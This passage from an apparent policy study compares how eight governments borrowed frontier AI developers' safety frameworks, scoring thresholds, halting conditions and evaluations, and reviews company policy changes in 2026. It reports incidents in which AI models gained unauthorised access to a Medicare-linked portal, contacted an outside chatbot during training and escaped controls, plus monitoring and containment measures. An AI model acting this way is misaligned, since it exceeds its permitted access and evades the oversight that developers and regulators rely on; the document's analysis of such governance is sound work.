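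The concerns remained in guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, and its 2025 revision made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Officials also turned to emergency management, a much older part of the Chinese state. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and two months later Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

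As Zhang and colleagues explain, China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. TC260 used the same phases in its guidelines for generative AI, a clear case of a government applying an existing framework to a new problem. The guidelines also sort incidents into ten categories taken from an existing national standard, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

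China's emergency apparatus soon responded to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act on a user's computer. Many Chinese companies and local governments began using it in early 2026. Regulators restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies, and the national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand instructions and delete important data. The industry alliance advised organisations to monitor the agent in real time and shut down abnormal behaviour. The authorities reacted quickly, but the agent was already in wide use, and developers' safety policies are supposed to apply before that point.

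### Yellow lines, red lines and company pledges

The closest Chinese counterpart to the developer template came from outside the government. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research organisation, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as a model for developers. It sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark unacceptable risk. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or public release.

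The framework has detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. One biological red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which the framework links to WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two sets of test questions that American researchers developed. Under the framework, developers should predict a model's abilities before building it, assess it before release and monitor it afterwards. These features alone earn at least 10 of the 18 points on the fidelity scale, with full marks for thresholds, mitigations, both kinds of halting and the timing of tests. A stricter reader would take a point off each kind of halting, because crossing a red line "can" lead to restrictions but does not have to.

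The framework emulates the developers' policies, using the same main mechanism with its own two-colour scheme. But a laboratory's framework does not bind the government or other companies.

Company pledges are looser. Seventeen firms, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the first version of the pledges in December 2024. They promised to assess models before release, test them throughout their life cycle and fix vulnerabilities promptly. The July 2025 version added a promise to assess misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. Neither version sets a threshold for dangerous capabilities, so the pledges are closer to what policy transfer theory calls inspiration.

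Practice seems to lag behind both texts. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities but did not release the results. Publication is an imperfect measure, since a company can run careful tests and keep the results secret.

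### A proposal to fit the template into emergency planning

Zhang and colleagues argue that Chinese regulators could adopt frontier safety policies without building a new system. They assign the parts of the developer template, along with some related practices, to the four phases of emergency response. The Chinese government has not adopted their proposal.

| Phase | What developers and authorities would do |
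|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set capability thresholds, plan safeguards for each, and agree on channels for reporting |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly for dangerous abilities and watch for suspicious use |
| Response and rescue | Restrict or suspend a dangerous model and tell the authorities |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate what went wrong, revise the safety policy and rehearse for the next case |

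The plan would rely on the registration system for enforcement. Providers already have to document their training data and monitoring plans, and then pass the tests for the 31 risks, before offering a model to the public. Zhang and colleagues would also require a safety policy and tests for catastrophic risk. In the policy, a company would have to name at least several thresholds beyond the model's present abilities and describe what it would do if the model reached each one. The state could let companies choose the thresholds or set them itself.

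This is deliberate policy translation, and it meets several of Rose's conditions. The change would be small, the agencies already exist, and Chinese officials already use the vocabulary. A government-affiliated research institute has also done some of the groundwork. In November 2025 it tested fifteen code-writing models, judged two of them high risk, and referred in its report to the frameworks of major AI developers.

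But the match is partly due to how general the four phases are. Almost any sensible safety policy involves preparing for trouble and watching for it, so the template would fit most countries' emergency systems about as well. The earthquake comparison that Zhang and colleagues use to explain early warning is also limited, because a developer can decide not to train the next model, whereas nobody can decide not to have an earthquake. A monitoring system can warn of danger without giving anyone the duty to stop, and emergency planning is less likely to supply that duty than any other part of the template.

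Another difficulty is that registration takes place before a public release, so a company that used a dangerous model only internally might never register it. Requiring the safety policy at registration would work better if it also covered models that a company had not yet decided to release.

### How close did the two governments come?

The scores below cover South Korea's Act and decree, and the four Chinese state texts taken together. They leave out the Korean notice, which was still a draft in August 2026, and the non-binding Korean guidelines.

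| Element | South Korea | Score | China | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | A compute figure and a judgement about severe risk | 1 | Risk grades that partly depend on intelligence | 1 |
| Model weight security | None | 0 | Tampering with a model counts as an incident | 1 |
| Deployment mitigations | A general duty to reduce risk | 1 | General technical measures | 1 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | The ministry can suspend a service | 1 | No public release without an assessment, mainly of content | 1 |
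| Conditions for halting development | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| Full capability elicitation | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Assessment throughout the life cycle | 1 | Tests before release, mostly for other risks | 1 |
| Accountability | Results go to the minister, with no date in the Act | 1 | A regulator checks each service before release | 2 |
| Updating | None | 0 | Providers review their response after an emergency | 1 |
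| Total | | 5 | | 8 |

China's lead over South Korea means little, because China's four texts have more chances to mention an element than South Korea's one law and its decree. Half of China's points (those for halting deployment, timing and accountability) come from the Interim Measures. These took effect a month before Anthropic published its policy, so those points cannot be the result of borrowing from developers.

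China's binding rules therefore belong in the non-transfer category. The governance framework is a possible case of inspiration. It covers two of the risks that worry the developers, weapons and loss of control, and Chinese officials had attended the Bletchley summit, but neither fact shows that it was based on a company's policy. The strongest case of transfer in China is the laboratory's, which has not yet become government policy.

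South Korea's Act as a whole is a hybrid that takes its structure from Europe, a numerical threshold from the United States and a term from Canada. Compared with the developer template alone, Article 32 counts as inspiration, most likely relayed through the summits and Senate Bill 1047. It scores the same as the statement ministers signed in Seoul, although a Korean minister can enforce the Act.

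The absence of any rule on halting development fits what domestic regulatory traditions predict, but it does little to distinguish between explanations, because governments also avoided the subject at the Seoul summit and in the network of institutes. The difference in legal form is more useful. South Korea and China both sent representatives to Bletchley and Seoul, where they heard much the same ideas. South Korea then wrote a compute threshold into a decree, while China added AI risks to the emergency response system it uses for earthquakes and epidemics. Their earlier ways of regulating largely explain this difference, which attending the same summits cannot explain.

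## Which explanation fits the wider set of countries?

The contrast between South Korea and China favours regulatory tradition over summits as an explanation, but two countries can differ for many reasons. Britain and South Korea both hosted a summit and both belong to the network of institutes, so neither case can be used to separate the effect of hosting from that of membership. Japan, Singapore, Canada, Australia and India combine these factors in other ways. They also allow a test of a simpler explanation, that a country with no frontier developers has little use for rules addressed to them.

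### Five more governments

The scores below use the same 18-point scale as before. A general duty to keep an AI system secure counts as a mention of weight security. This is generous, because the template is about theft of the model itself.

Japan's main text is the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, which cover every company that develops, provides or uses AI. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry revised them in March 2026. In their *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026), the ministries advise developers of the most advanced systems to also consult a code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries launched under Japan's presidency in 2023. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) also referred to the Hiroshima process in a separate guideline in January 2026. Under the G7 principles, developers should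 reduce risks before and throughout deployment, guard against intruders and insiders, and publish their risk management policies. The AI Guidelines for Business mention five template elements: weight security, mitigations, timing, accountability, and updating through a repeating cycle of risk analysis and review. They omit thresholds, elicitation and both kinds of halting. They reproduce the G7 principles, but they are a case of non-transfer of the developer template.

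Singapore still relies on the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), which the government-founded AI Verify Foundation published with the country's media and technology regulator. It is the only one of the five texts that mentions thresholds. It leaves "space for policymakers to define the model risk thresholds" above which extra oversight would apply, whereas California lets companies set them. The framework also mentions security, mitigations, evaluation and outside testing, but not halting, elicitation or the revision of company policies. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta gave feedback on it, so its drafters had access to people who knew the developers' ideas, which makes inspiration plausible but not proven. A newer framework, announced in the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026),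 advises organisations that deploy AI agents and does not replace the older one.

Canada has the oldest text. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2023) appeared in September 2023, the same month as Anthropic's policy, as a stopgap until a planned AI law. Signatories promise to assess possible misuse, test their systems against attack, commission outside audits before release, keep a database of incidents and put necessary mitigations in place before deployment. The last promise comes close to a condition for halting deployment, but the code does not say that a company must wait if its mitigations are late. The code mentions six elements and omits thresholds, elicitation and halting development. It appeared too early to have borrowed much from developers' policies, so it counts as non-transfer. The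 code remains in place, but the planned law expired in Parliament, and a legal analysis on Mondaq judged the national strategy of June 2026 unlikely to revive it.

Australia changed direction in little more than a year. In October 2025 the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) reduced the ten guardrails of an earlier voluntary standard to six practices. White & Case, in *Australia launches new AI guidance*, took this as a reason to doubt the future of the government's proposed mandatory guardrails. Then, on 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced binding duties for frontier AI companies, with a regulator to enforce them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists independent evaluation, security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapid notice of incidents. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI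 regulator, frontier model security obligations*, adds risk assessments and continuing disclosure of a safety and security framework. Signatories to the EU code must write a document of the same name, so relayed inspiration is possible. The plan mentions security, mitigations, testing and accountability but contains no thresholds of its own, although a company's framework might.

India's general policy, the India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, is voluntary and relies mostly on existing laws. The two commitments announced at the New Delhi summit address frontier developers more directly than any other Indian text. They cover studying how people use AI and testing it in more languages and settings. They earn one point, for mentioning tests, and omit the other eight elements. The general guidelines might earn a few more for mitigations and accountability, as most AI policies would.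 India is also a case of non-transfer, but the low score does not make its priorities trivial. A safeguard that works in English but fails in Hindi is a real weakness, and the network of institutes, to which India does not belong, also tells evaluators to check for it.

| Element | Japan | Singapore | Canada | Australia (plan) | India (commitments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
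| Model weight security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deployment mitigations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditions for halting development | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full capability elicitation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accountability | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Updating | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

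Australia's score is provisional because a bill could add or remove elements. The government has not set a date for introducing the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Canada's score is the most open to dispute because a more generous reader could give full marks for its outside audits and pre-deployment tests, which would raise the total to 8.

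### Eight countries side by side

In the next table, a country has a home developer if a company based there signed the Seoul commitments. This rough measure leaves out DeepSeek, for example, and counts Google DeepMind as British although its parent company is American.

| Country | Summit role | Institute network | Home developer | Regulatory tradition | Legal form of the text | Score | Likely route from developers |
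|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Hosted in 2023, co-hosted in 2024 | Member | Google DeepMind | Existing regulators and guidance | Voluntary guidance | 16 | Direct |
| South Korea | Co-hosted in 2024 | Member | Naver, Samsung | Act, decree and notice | Binding law | 5 | Relayed through summits and an American bill |
| China | Attended, but stayed out of the Seoul agreements | Outside | Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI | Registration, standards and emergency plans | Binding rules and state guidance | 8 | Perhaps relayed, in guidance only |
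| Japan | Participant | Member | None | Voluntary guidelines | Voluntary guidelines | 5 | None shown |
| Singapore | Participant | Member | None | Voluntary frameworks, then sector rules | Voluntary framework | 5 | Perhaps direct, through feedback |
| Canada | Participant | Member | Cohere | General laws and voluntary codes | Voluntary code | 6 | None shown |
| Australia | Participant | Member | None | General laws and voluntary standards | Planned law | 4 | Perhaps relayed through the EU code |
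| India | Hosted in 2026 | Outside | None | Existing laws and voluntary guidelines | Voluntary commitments | 1 | None shown |

All eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, so signing it cannot explain any difference between them. They differ in hosting, network membership and home developers, and comparing average scores is a simple way to look for an effect of each.

| Group | Average in the group | Average outside it | Average in the group without Britain |
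|---|---|---|---|
| Summit hosts | 7.3 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Network members | 6.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Countries with a home developer | 8.8 | 3.8 | 6.3 |

The hosts score higher on average only because of Britain. Without it, the two remaining hosts score lower on average than the countries that never hosted, and the network members' lead shrinks to half a point, well within the scoring error. Only the gap between countries with and without a home developer remains large enough to discuss.

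That gap is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a high score may show only that a government already had general rules on testing and oversight. Of the 70 ways to choose four countries from the eight, only three give an average as high as that of the four countries with home developers, so a random choice would do as well about 4% of the time. But half of China's eight points come from measures older than any developer's policy. Without those four points, 10 of the 70 choices do at least as well, or 14%. Canada's points have the same problem, since its code is about as old as the first developer policy.

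The number of elements with full marks better shows whether a government preserved how the template works. Britain has seven, China has one (for a regulator's check before release) and the other six countries have none. None of these three factors explains why Britain was almost alone, since South Korea also hosted a summit, joined the network and has home developers, yet it scored 5.

The British and South Korean cases differ most obviously in how officials drafted the texts. British officials were in contact with developers as they wrote, and they could include a detailed mechanism because nobody would have to enforce it. South Korean officials worked later, from texts that had already lost most of the detail, and had to produce something a ministry could apply. Direct contact may therefore matter more than any lasting feature of a country. Singapore's case is a reason for caution, since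 its drafters also heard from developers but adopted only the idea of a threshold.

### Do countries without developers need such rules?

A government with no frontier developers in its country cannot inspect a training run or order a company to stop one. Its citizens and businesses mostly encounter AI as a finished product from abroad. One would expect such a government to write rules for users and leave rules about development to the countries where it takes place.

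Some recent texts fit this expectation well. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Centre adopted report on frontier models' impact on cyber security* (2026) describes Australian guidance that told organisations of all kinds to patch their systems daily and expose fewer of them to attack. Digital Watch's *Singapore advisory warns frontier AI could accelerate cybersecurity risks* reports that Singapore issued similar advice. Both governments took a dangerous ability seriously and addressed the potential victims, who were within their reach.

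Canada and Japan are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Both belong to the G7 and the network, neither hosted a summit, both signed the Paris Call, and both rely on voluntary texts. The main difference for this purpose is that Canada has Cohere. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes the country as home to one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world. If having a developer created demand for the template, Canada should be well ahead of Japan, but it leads by only one point.

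Perhaps the type of developer matters. METR found that Cohere's policy emphasises risks in particular domains rather than catastrophic risk alone. The threats it covers include malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. Cohere, Naver and the Chinese signatories all lacked published capability thresholds. But Canada's code is older than Cohere's policy, and Britain borrowed mainly from an American company before Google DeepMind had finished its own policy. Both cases count against the idea that governments adopt the template only when their own developers do.

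South Korea is a more direct problem for the explanation. According to the government, no model met the law's criteria when it took effect, so legislators had written binding duties that did not yet apply to any company.

Australia has no home developer, yet it plans some of the strictest duties of the eight. It can impose them because they are conditions for operating in the country. Australia cannot stop a company in San Francisco from training a model, but it can refuse to let that company sell the model locally until an independent evaluator has examined it. The lack of home developers may therefore do more to explain which duties a government imposes than whether it imposes any. If so, countries without developers would likely keep the elements that concern release and drop those that concern training.

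The scores are consistent with that, since none of the four countries without a home developer has anything on halting development. However, South Korea, China and Canada have developers and also have nothing on halting development. The Australian plan also includes security controls during development, which the government could probably enforce only by excluding a company that refused to show its evidence.

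### Why did Australia break away?

Japan, Singapore and Australia are alike on every yes-or-no factor in the table. They belong to the network, have not hosted a summit, have no home developer, and until recently relied on voluntary AI guidance. All the explanations so far predict that they will behave the same way. Two did, but the third announced a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties.

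The immediate cause was an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government commissioned a review in September, after OpenAI reported the breach. According to Xinhua, the review made 18 recommendations, including that the government consider compulsory reporting of misaligned behaviour and criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply. The government accepted all 18 recommendations.

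An incident can explain when a government acts without explaining the rules it drafts. Australia needed some response to the breach, and incident reporting was an obvious one. The breach alone did not create a need to make companies disclose a safety framework, which California and the EU already required by then. If drafts of the Australian bill use the EU's definitions, the timing would have a domestic cause and the content a foreign one. Diffusion researchers who looked only at the date would count the case as independent causation.

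The same incidents may now push other governments in the same direction. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) links global unease about advanced AI to a string of hacking cases involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If Japan or Canada announced similar mandatory safeguards in 2027, they might be following Australia or reacting to the same news.

Britain and Australia have similar legal traditions, belong to the network, and depend on American models. Less than four weeks after Albanese announced a law requiring independent tests, Britain's business secretary rejected one because he feared losing access to those models. EconoTimes reports that the Australian government expected its framework to build trust and attract investment. Ministers in similar positions drew opposite conclusions about how developers would respond to regulation. The effect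 of dependence on foreign models on policy therefore depends on how likely ministers think the companies are to leave, and neither government has yet had to test its judgment.

The explanation from tradition could still fit Australia if the country's tradition is taken to be a tough line on American technology companies. Australia had already set a minimum age for social media accounts and pressed foreign platforms to pay for news. This description is reasonable, but few people would have chosen it in October 2025, when the government was simplifying its voluntary guidance.

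### Vocabulary, tests and legal form

The three original predictions may be compatible, with each explaining a different part of policy. Summits could spread a vocabulary, the network could spread testing methods, and tradition could determine the legal form. This combination is attractive because each explanation would cover the part of policy that the people involved control.

The vocabulary in these documents supports the summit explanation, but it could also have come from other sources. Canada's 2023 code refers to "advanced generative AI systems", while its 2026 strategy refers to "frontier AI companies". Australia's plan and Singapore's cybersecurity advice also use the word "frontier". The summits had used it since 2023, but by 2026 newspapers and the companies themselves were using it too. Japan had attended every summit in the series, but its ministries' 2026 guidelines kept the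 phrase "advanced AI systems" from the G7, a forum the Japanese government had led.

The word "threshold" spread much less. Among the five texts, it is prominent only in Singapore's framework, which appeared within weeks of the Seoul summit. The framework had so many contributors that much of it was probably written before ministers met, so the timing is weak evidence that the idea came from the summit.

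The table provides almost no evidence about testing methods, because nearly all the texts in it are older than the network's first full guidance, published in July 2026. Only Australia's plan came later, and its announcement gave no testing method. All five new cases score zero on elicitation, which the network covers in detail. Those scores would be evidence against the network's influence only if governments had had time to revise their texts.

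A member's testing practice may also resemble the network's because the network borrowed it from that member. Singapore's 2024 framework noted a lack of tools for testing dangerous capabilities. Two years later, the Government of Singapore reported that it had finished a starter kit for testing applications of language models and was helping to write an international standard for testing generative AI. Its AI assurance sandbox had tested 30 applications in 14 sectors. The network's guidance then drew on the starter kit.

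*How national narratives drive AI policy* (Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for separating technical work from law. Yang and colleagues compared the United States, China and the European Union and traced differences in policy to each one's beliefs about its identity and the proper role of government. They concluded that cooperation was most practical in narrow technical areas where countries need the same thing. Testing methods fit that description. However, their comparison includes only one of the eight countries considered here, China.

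Tradition fits the legal form of seven of the eight texts, all but Australia's plan. The best direct evidence comes from Singapore, where officials explained their method. The government wrote in May 2026 that it would legislate where necessary but had found it useful to test its assumptions through voluntary frameworks first. It is now assessing whether Singapore needs an AI law covering all sectors. If it passes one, that would still fit tradition, because it would follow the sequence officials described. A critic could fairly reply that this makes the explanation hard to refute.

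The evidence is also partly circular. The descriptions of tradition for Japan, Singapore and India come mostly from earlier AI policy, so the table partly explains voluntary AI guidance with previous voluntary AI guidance. The descriptions for South Korea and China draw partly on older fields such as telecommunications and disaster planning. A fairer test would describe each country's tradition from how it regulates medicines or aircraft, before looking at its AI texts.

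### Would more countries settle it?

Eight countries are too few to distinguish between this many explanations. Four yes-or-no questions about each country (whether it hosted a summit, belongs to the network, has a home developer, and usually regulates new technology through binding rules) give 16 possible combinations of answers. The eight countries fill only six of them, and Japan, Singapore and Australia share one. For example, the set includes no country that is outside the network, lacks a home developer and usually regulates through binding rules. The factors also tend to occur together, because a country with frontier developers is more likely to be invited to help run a summit, and a government that already cares about safety is more likely to join the network.

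The scores are also uncertain because they rest on one reading of each text. South Korea, Japan, Singapore, Canada and Australia all score between 4 and 6, so a second reader could easily rank them differently. Britain would still lead under almost any rereading, including the stricter one that gives it 14.

A much larger comparison exists, but on a different subject. In Project Syndicate's *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (2026), J.P. Singh of George Mason University describes an analysis of AI strategies from more than 70 countries and several international organisations. His team used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. A strategy might be 40% economic competition, 35% research and 25% ethics. Countries whose documents have similar mixtures form a cluster.

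EU countries clustered around balancing competitiveness with ethical and social concerns, while Latin American countries clustered around building on existing digital infrastructure. Spain appeared in both clusters. China and the United States clustered with no one else. Singh takes these patterns as signs that governments learn from and influence one another, including through networks that cross regions.

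China's isolation fits the explanation from tradition, but the clusters cannot prove that countries learned from one another, just as similar AI registers could not. The World Bank appeared close to many developing countries in the analysis and could have been a common source.

Singh reports nothing on frontier safety, and this kind of method would probably miss it. Suppose a 20,000-word national strategy contains a 200-word passage on capability thresholds. Removing that passage would cut only 1% of the text and hardly change the mixture of topics, but it would remove the entire developer template. Two countries could therefore look similar in Singh's analysis even if only one required a company to stop an unsafe release.

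A study could separate the explanations by scoring only the provisions addressed to frontier developers, with two readers scoring independently. The 27 countries whose ministers endorsed the Seoul statement would be a good starting sample, since they made the same promise on the same day and many of them never joined the network.

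## Does faithful transfer make good policy, and what happens when the original changes?

Better data on which governments followed the developers would still not show whether following them was wise. A government can faithfully copy a bad policy, or borrow a good one that the company abandons a few years later, as has happened with part of Britain's 2023 guidance.

### Three routes to failure

In their 2000 article, Dolowitz and Marsh named three ways borrowing a policy can lead to failure. In uninformed transfer, the borrower knows too little about the policy or how it works where it came from. In incomplete transfer, the borrower leaves out something that made the policy succeed. In inappropriate transfer, the borrower pays too little attention to how its circumstances differ from the source's.

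Britain's guidance was a mild case of uninformed transfer, because Anthropic's policy was five weeks old and nobody could have told officials how it worked in practice. Later borrowers had less excuse for being uninformed. An official who took the thresholds from the 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* without reading the rest might not notice that the company's leadership can reject its safety group's advice on safeguards.

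South Korea's law is an example of incomplete transfer. It uses a compute threshold as a trigger but has no rule that stops a company whose safeguards are not ready.

An example of inappropriate transfer has to be hypothetical. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's policy allows its chief executive to release more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so. This makes some sense for one company, because holding back achieves less once a rival has released an equally dangerous model. But a government can regulate the rival too, and if it copied the clause, the least careful company would set the standard for all the others.

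Lodge and James object that these labels redescribe failure instead of explaining it. If a voluntary code fails to prevent a dangerous release, a critic can always say that officials left out something essential, because otherwise the code would have worked. The same omission would have looked like sensible adaptation if the code had succeeded.

To test whether complete transfer makes better policy, researchers would have to measure success without looking at how the transfer took place. One person could judge how complete a transferred text was before knowing the results, while another judged the results without having seen the text. If complete transfers then did better than incomplete ones, calling a transfer incomplete would help explain why it failed.

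The absence of catastrophe would be a poor measure of a policy's success. If a policy halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, a country with the policy would have a 98.5% chance of avoiding one for three years, but a country without it would still have a 97% chance. Researchers would need to study more frequent events, for example by measuring how quickly a company stops a model that has escaped its controls.

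Some companies already publish such figures. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI says it can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A regulator that collected these times from every developer could compare them before and after a new rule.

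### Did the original deserve copying?

Coggins and colleagues examined what OpenAI's April 2025 policy requires the company to do. They used affordance theory, which studies how strongly an object pushes its users towards or away from an action. In their terms, a policy can demand an action, request it, encourage it or merely allow it. They compared OpenAI's policy with a list of 24 categories of AI risk from the academic literature.

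Researchers found that the policy requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in three more. In the other 18, including fraud, privacy and unfair discrimination, it only allows evaluation. It requires nothing, because the chief executive appoints the safety group, decides its resources and can act without it. A board committee oversees the chief executive's decisions.

Part of this result follows from the method. No voluntary policy could demand anything in the paper's sense, since a company can always ignore its own policy. A company also has good reason to leave most of the 24 categories out of a policy on catastrophic risk. The paper's claim that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "Medium" abilities is weaker still. OpenAI had dropped that label because it did not affect decisions, and any policy with a threshold allows the release of models below it.

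The finding about the chief executive matters more for a government that borrows the policy. A law can turn a request into a demand by adding a regulator and a penalty, but not if officials also copy the discretion that the company reserved for its leaders.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, scored twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The table compares the industry's combined best practice with the median company in each area.

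| Area | Best of all companies combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identification: finding and modelling risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation: acceptable risk and thresholds | 39% | 17% |

Thresholds are the most distinctive part of the developer template, but they belong to the area where even the companies' combined best practices score lowest. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it relied on unmeasurable terms such as "severe". Most scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already identified. For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

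These standards are harsh for such a young industry, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. They also scored what companies had written, so a company with good habits but a thin document would score badly.

By these scores, a government that copied the best single policy word for word would get 34%, while one that took the best provision from each company would get 54%. Hybridization would therefore beat copying by 20 percentage points, provided that the borrowed parts worked together.

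The Future of Life Institute's newer *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares companies' conduct more broadly. Anthropic again had the highest overall grade, and xAI, DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. Mistral came last although the EU has some of the most developed AI rules, so strict law in a company's home market does not by itself produce a good grade.

Both assessments take prevention as the main task. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers have neglected what happens when prevention fails. A company's policy sets out what that company will do when a model reaches a threshold. It does not cover what cloud providers, power companies, rival developers or regulators should do if a model has already escaped, or what each can expect from the others. Each may hold back because it doubts the others will act. Better preparation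 would benefit everyone, but the company that slows down or pays for standby staff bears the cost, so companies tend to prepare too little.

Other fields have ways around this problem. Countries must report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear operators share a scale for classifying accidents. Mengesha proposes a registry of responses to AI emergencies. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's network but does not go on to improve itself. Developers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised.

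Mengesha concedes that organisations might file impressive plans they could not carry out. But the diagnosis looks sound after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which one company's model harmed another company. The breach also exposed a weakness in prevention, since safeguards that depend on a company's estimate of a model's ability will come too late if the estimate is too low. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

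A government that copied the template faithfully would also copy its coordination gap. But it would be better placed than any company to fill that gap, since a developer cannot order an electricity network to file a plan.

### The case for borrowing it anyway

The template is more concrete than general principles about safe AI, such as a promise to develop it "responsibly", because it gives a company a particular point at which to act. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. It paused about two weeks of training on models meant for release and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the threshold, meaning that it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation brought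 stronger safeguards. The threshold was not the only reason OpenAI slowed down, since the Hugging Face breach was also pushing it to do so.

Outsiders can also check part of what a company has promised. SaferAI's researchers gave quotations and reasons for 780 scores, which would be impossible with a one-page statement of values. They could not check whether the companies did what they had said in writing they would do.

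The other argument for the template is timing. In the autumn of 2023 governments had voluntary commitments and general principles, but no tested policy for frontier AI to borrow instead. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, describes one aim in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) as forcing developers to work urgently on safeguards. If a company may not train a more capable model until certain protections exist, it has a reason to build them. Governments also wanted safeguards built quickly, and waiting for proof would have meant having no rule while the companies carried on. The template was a reasonable place to start, though the scores suggest that officials should have expected to replace much of it.

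### What the companies changed in 2026

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces the elements of Anthropic's first policy, including its commitment to pause, through to version 2.2. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

The new document opens with Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry and sets out the company's own plans separately, in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap". Regular "Risk Reports", some with external review, cover the dangers of Anthropic's models. The appendices now contain commitments that relate to competitors and notes on the old safety levels, which were once central to the policy. Anthropic said the changes kept what had worked and made its decisions more transparent.

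Outsiders get more information about what Anthropic thinks the risks are, in exchange for less assurance that it will stop. This is understandable for a company in a race, because a pause by one careful developer may only put a less careful one in front. A government can require every company in its market to stop under the same conditions, so it does not face the problem in the same form. It may still fear losing business or access to other countries, as British ministers do.

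OpenAI changed its framework for other reasons. Constantin reports that the company decided in August to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, because the framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the framework now works. 日本時事新聞 explains that OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and reviews the model and its safeguards before each move to the next.

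- During research, the company relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's behaviour. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and has its strongest models try to break out.
- During internal use, staff give the model access to the internet, company messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk, and relies more on the model's own behaviour and on software that blocks dangerous requests.
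- After public release, it adds investigations that look for misuse across many accounts. The most capable models also undergo outside testing before release.

The 2023 policies focused on what a model could do, and much of their testing was meant to prepare for release. The new account pays far more attention to the harm a model might cause before anyone outside the company has used it.

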